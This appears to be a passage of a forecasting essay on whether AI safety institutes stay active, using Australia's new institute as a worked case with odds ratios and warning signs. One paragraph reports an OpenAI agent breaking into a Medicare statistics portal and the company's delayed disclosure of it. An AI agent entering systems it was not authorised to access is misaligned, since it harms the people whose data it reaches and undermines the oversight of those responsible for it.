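The evidence for treating vacancies as a warning sign is weak. Gray lists rising staff vacancies and fewer, lower-profile meetings as features of organisations that linger in a stripped-down form, but leaves the causes to future work. The US centre has had no permanent director since July 2026, but its public reports had reportedly stopped in June, so the vacancy came too late to be a warning. The removal of the previous director in April would have been a better warning.

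Job titles are a poor guide to technical hires. A forecaster learns more by counting the people who have run evaluations before and checking whether they are still there a year later.

Testing a first named model is the strongest of these signs, because it is a small version of the outcome being forecast. Suppose three-quarters of the institutes active in their third year tested a named model within 24 months, and a quarter of the others did. A first test then triples the odds of being active, and two years without one divides them by three. The invented institute's chance would rise from 39 per cent to 66 per cent with a test, or fall to 18 per cent without one. Those shares are guesses too, but it is hard to think of reasonable shares that would make the sign unimportant.

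The gap since the last publication needs more careful interpretation. Gray suggests comparing an organisation with its own past and asking whether its activity is sustained or comes in bursts. If an institute averages four test results a year, published at random times, it has about a 14 per cent chance of a six-month silence after a publication and a 5 per cent chance of a nine-month one. An institute that averages one result a year will go a full year without publishing 37 per cent of the time, even if nothing is wrong. Nine months without a publication would therefore be a real warning sign at the British institute, but almost no evidence of trouble at a small one.

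These signs also overlap. An institute that can't find a director will struggle to hire testers, and without testers it won't publish. A forecaster who sees all four should count them as perhaps two pieces of evidence.

### Australia's institute as a live forecast

Australia's AI Safety Institute is a good test case because it is new enough that its fate is still open, and some evidence about it already exists. The government announced it in November 2025 as a body inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Under the national AI plan, set out in the department's *Keep Australians safe*, the institute is to monitor, test and share information on AI's abilities and risks, and to advise regulators.

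The institute's first head, the philosopher Kate Conroy, started in May 2026, according to Australia's ABC News (2026). She is also keeping a role leading work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*. On 25 May, the government still described the institute as "currently being established" in its overview of an agreement with the British institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026).

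By July, Charlton, the minister responsible, was much more enthusiastic. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney, he said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations, but he didn't name any of the models. He also said that Paul Salmon, a safety scientist, was about to start as a research lead, and that the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

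The institute's first publication, released in August, was a report on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The department had commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a framework for understanding and managing those risks. The report is useful, but it doesn't test a named model.

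| Sign | Australia in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Director's post | Filled since May, by someone with a second role |
| Technical hires | Several with relevant experience; total not known |
| First named model tested | None known; the minister says testing has begun |
| Gap since the last publication | Nearly four months, with no earlier record to compare |

None of this is alarming for an institute whose head arrived seven months ago. But critics doubted from the start that it would have much influence. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, in the newsletter webcam, pointed out that it had no real powers and a fairly modest budget. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, asked whether the institute would be enough to keep Australians safe and called for more ambition.

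Then an outside event changed its prospects. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company didn't tell the government until September. In October a parliamentary inquiry recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a regulator that would enforce legal standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

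Under this plan, the institute would carry out the independent safety assessments and the regulator could penalise companies that refused them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The institute, which critics had called powerless six months earlier, might therefore end up with stronger backing for its tests than the British institute has. No forecaster scoring it at launch would have included this possibility.

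A clear question would be: during 2027, will the Australian institute run or commission a test of at least one named advanced AI model, with a credible public source naming the model by the end of March 2028? These are the adjustments, which are again judgements:

| Evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Experienced hires and a budget of A$29.9 million | 1.3 |
| Inside a ministry | 1.0 |
| Broad mandate | 0.9 |
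| Voluntary agreements with AI companies | 1.2 |
| Planned law that would give it models to assess | 1.5 |
| No named model in the first seven months | 0.8 |

The budget figure comes from Longterm Wiki, which doesn't give the period it covers, so it is weak evidence. The agreements with companies are better evidence. Anthropic has promised to share findings with the institute and take part in joint safety evaluations, and Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* refers to memorandums with frontier labs in the plural. But a promise to cooperate doesn't establish how early the testers will get a model or whether its safeguards will be off.

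Applied to a starting probability of 52 per cent, these ratios give 65 per cent if they are independent and 58 per cent if each is given half weight. A forecast of 60 per cent seems fair.

Another method gives about the same number. The institute has perhaps a 75 per cent chance of testing a particular model in 2027, since the minister says it is already testing. If it does, there may be an 80 per cent chance that outsiders learn which model it was. Multiplying the two gives 60 per cent. Separating the two steps makes it easier to see that the new law could raise the first probability but lower the second, because the institute might do more testing while a regulator kept its assessments confidential.

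The law is the most important thing to watch. According to Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, the government is expected to legislate the standards early in 2027. If Parliament passes them and keeps the institute's role, the forecast should rise to around 70 per cent. If the plan is abandoned, removing its ratio from the calculation leaves 53 per cent. The people who would do the assessments matter too. In November, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

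An earlier, smaller test is a project on how people can oversee capable AI systems, which Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, leads with the institute's support. In July Charlton expected results by the end of 2026. A delay of a month or two would mean very little. If the project has still reported no results by June 2027, and the institute has still not named a model it has tested, the forecast should fall to around 40 per cent.
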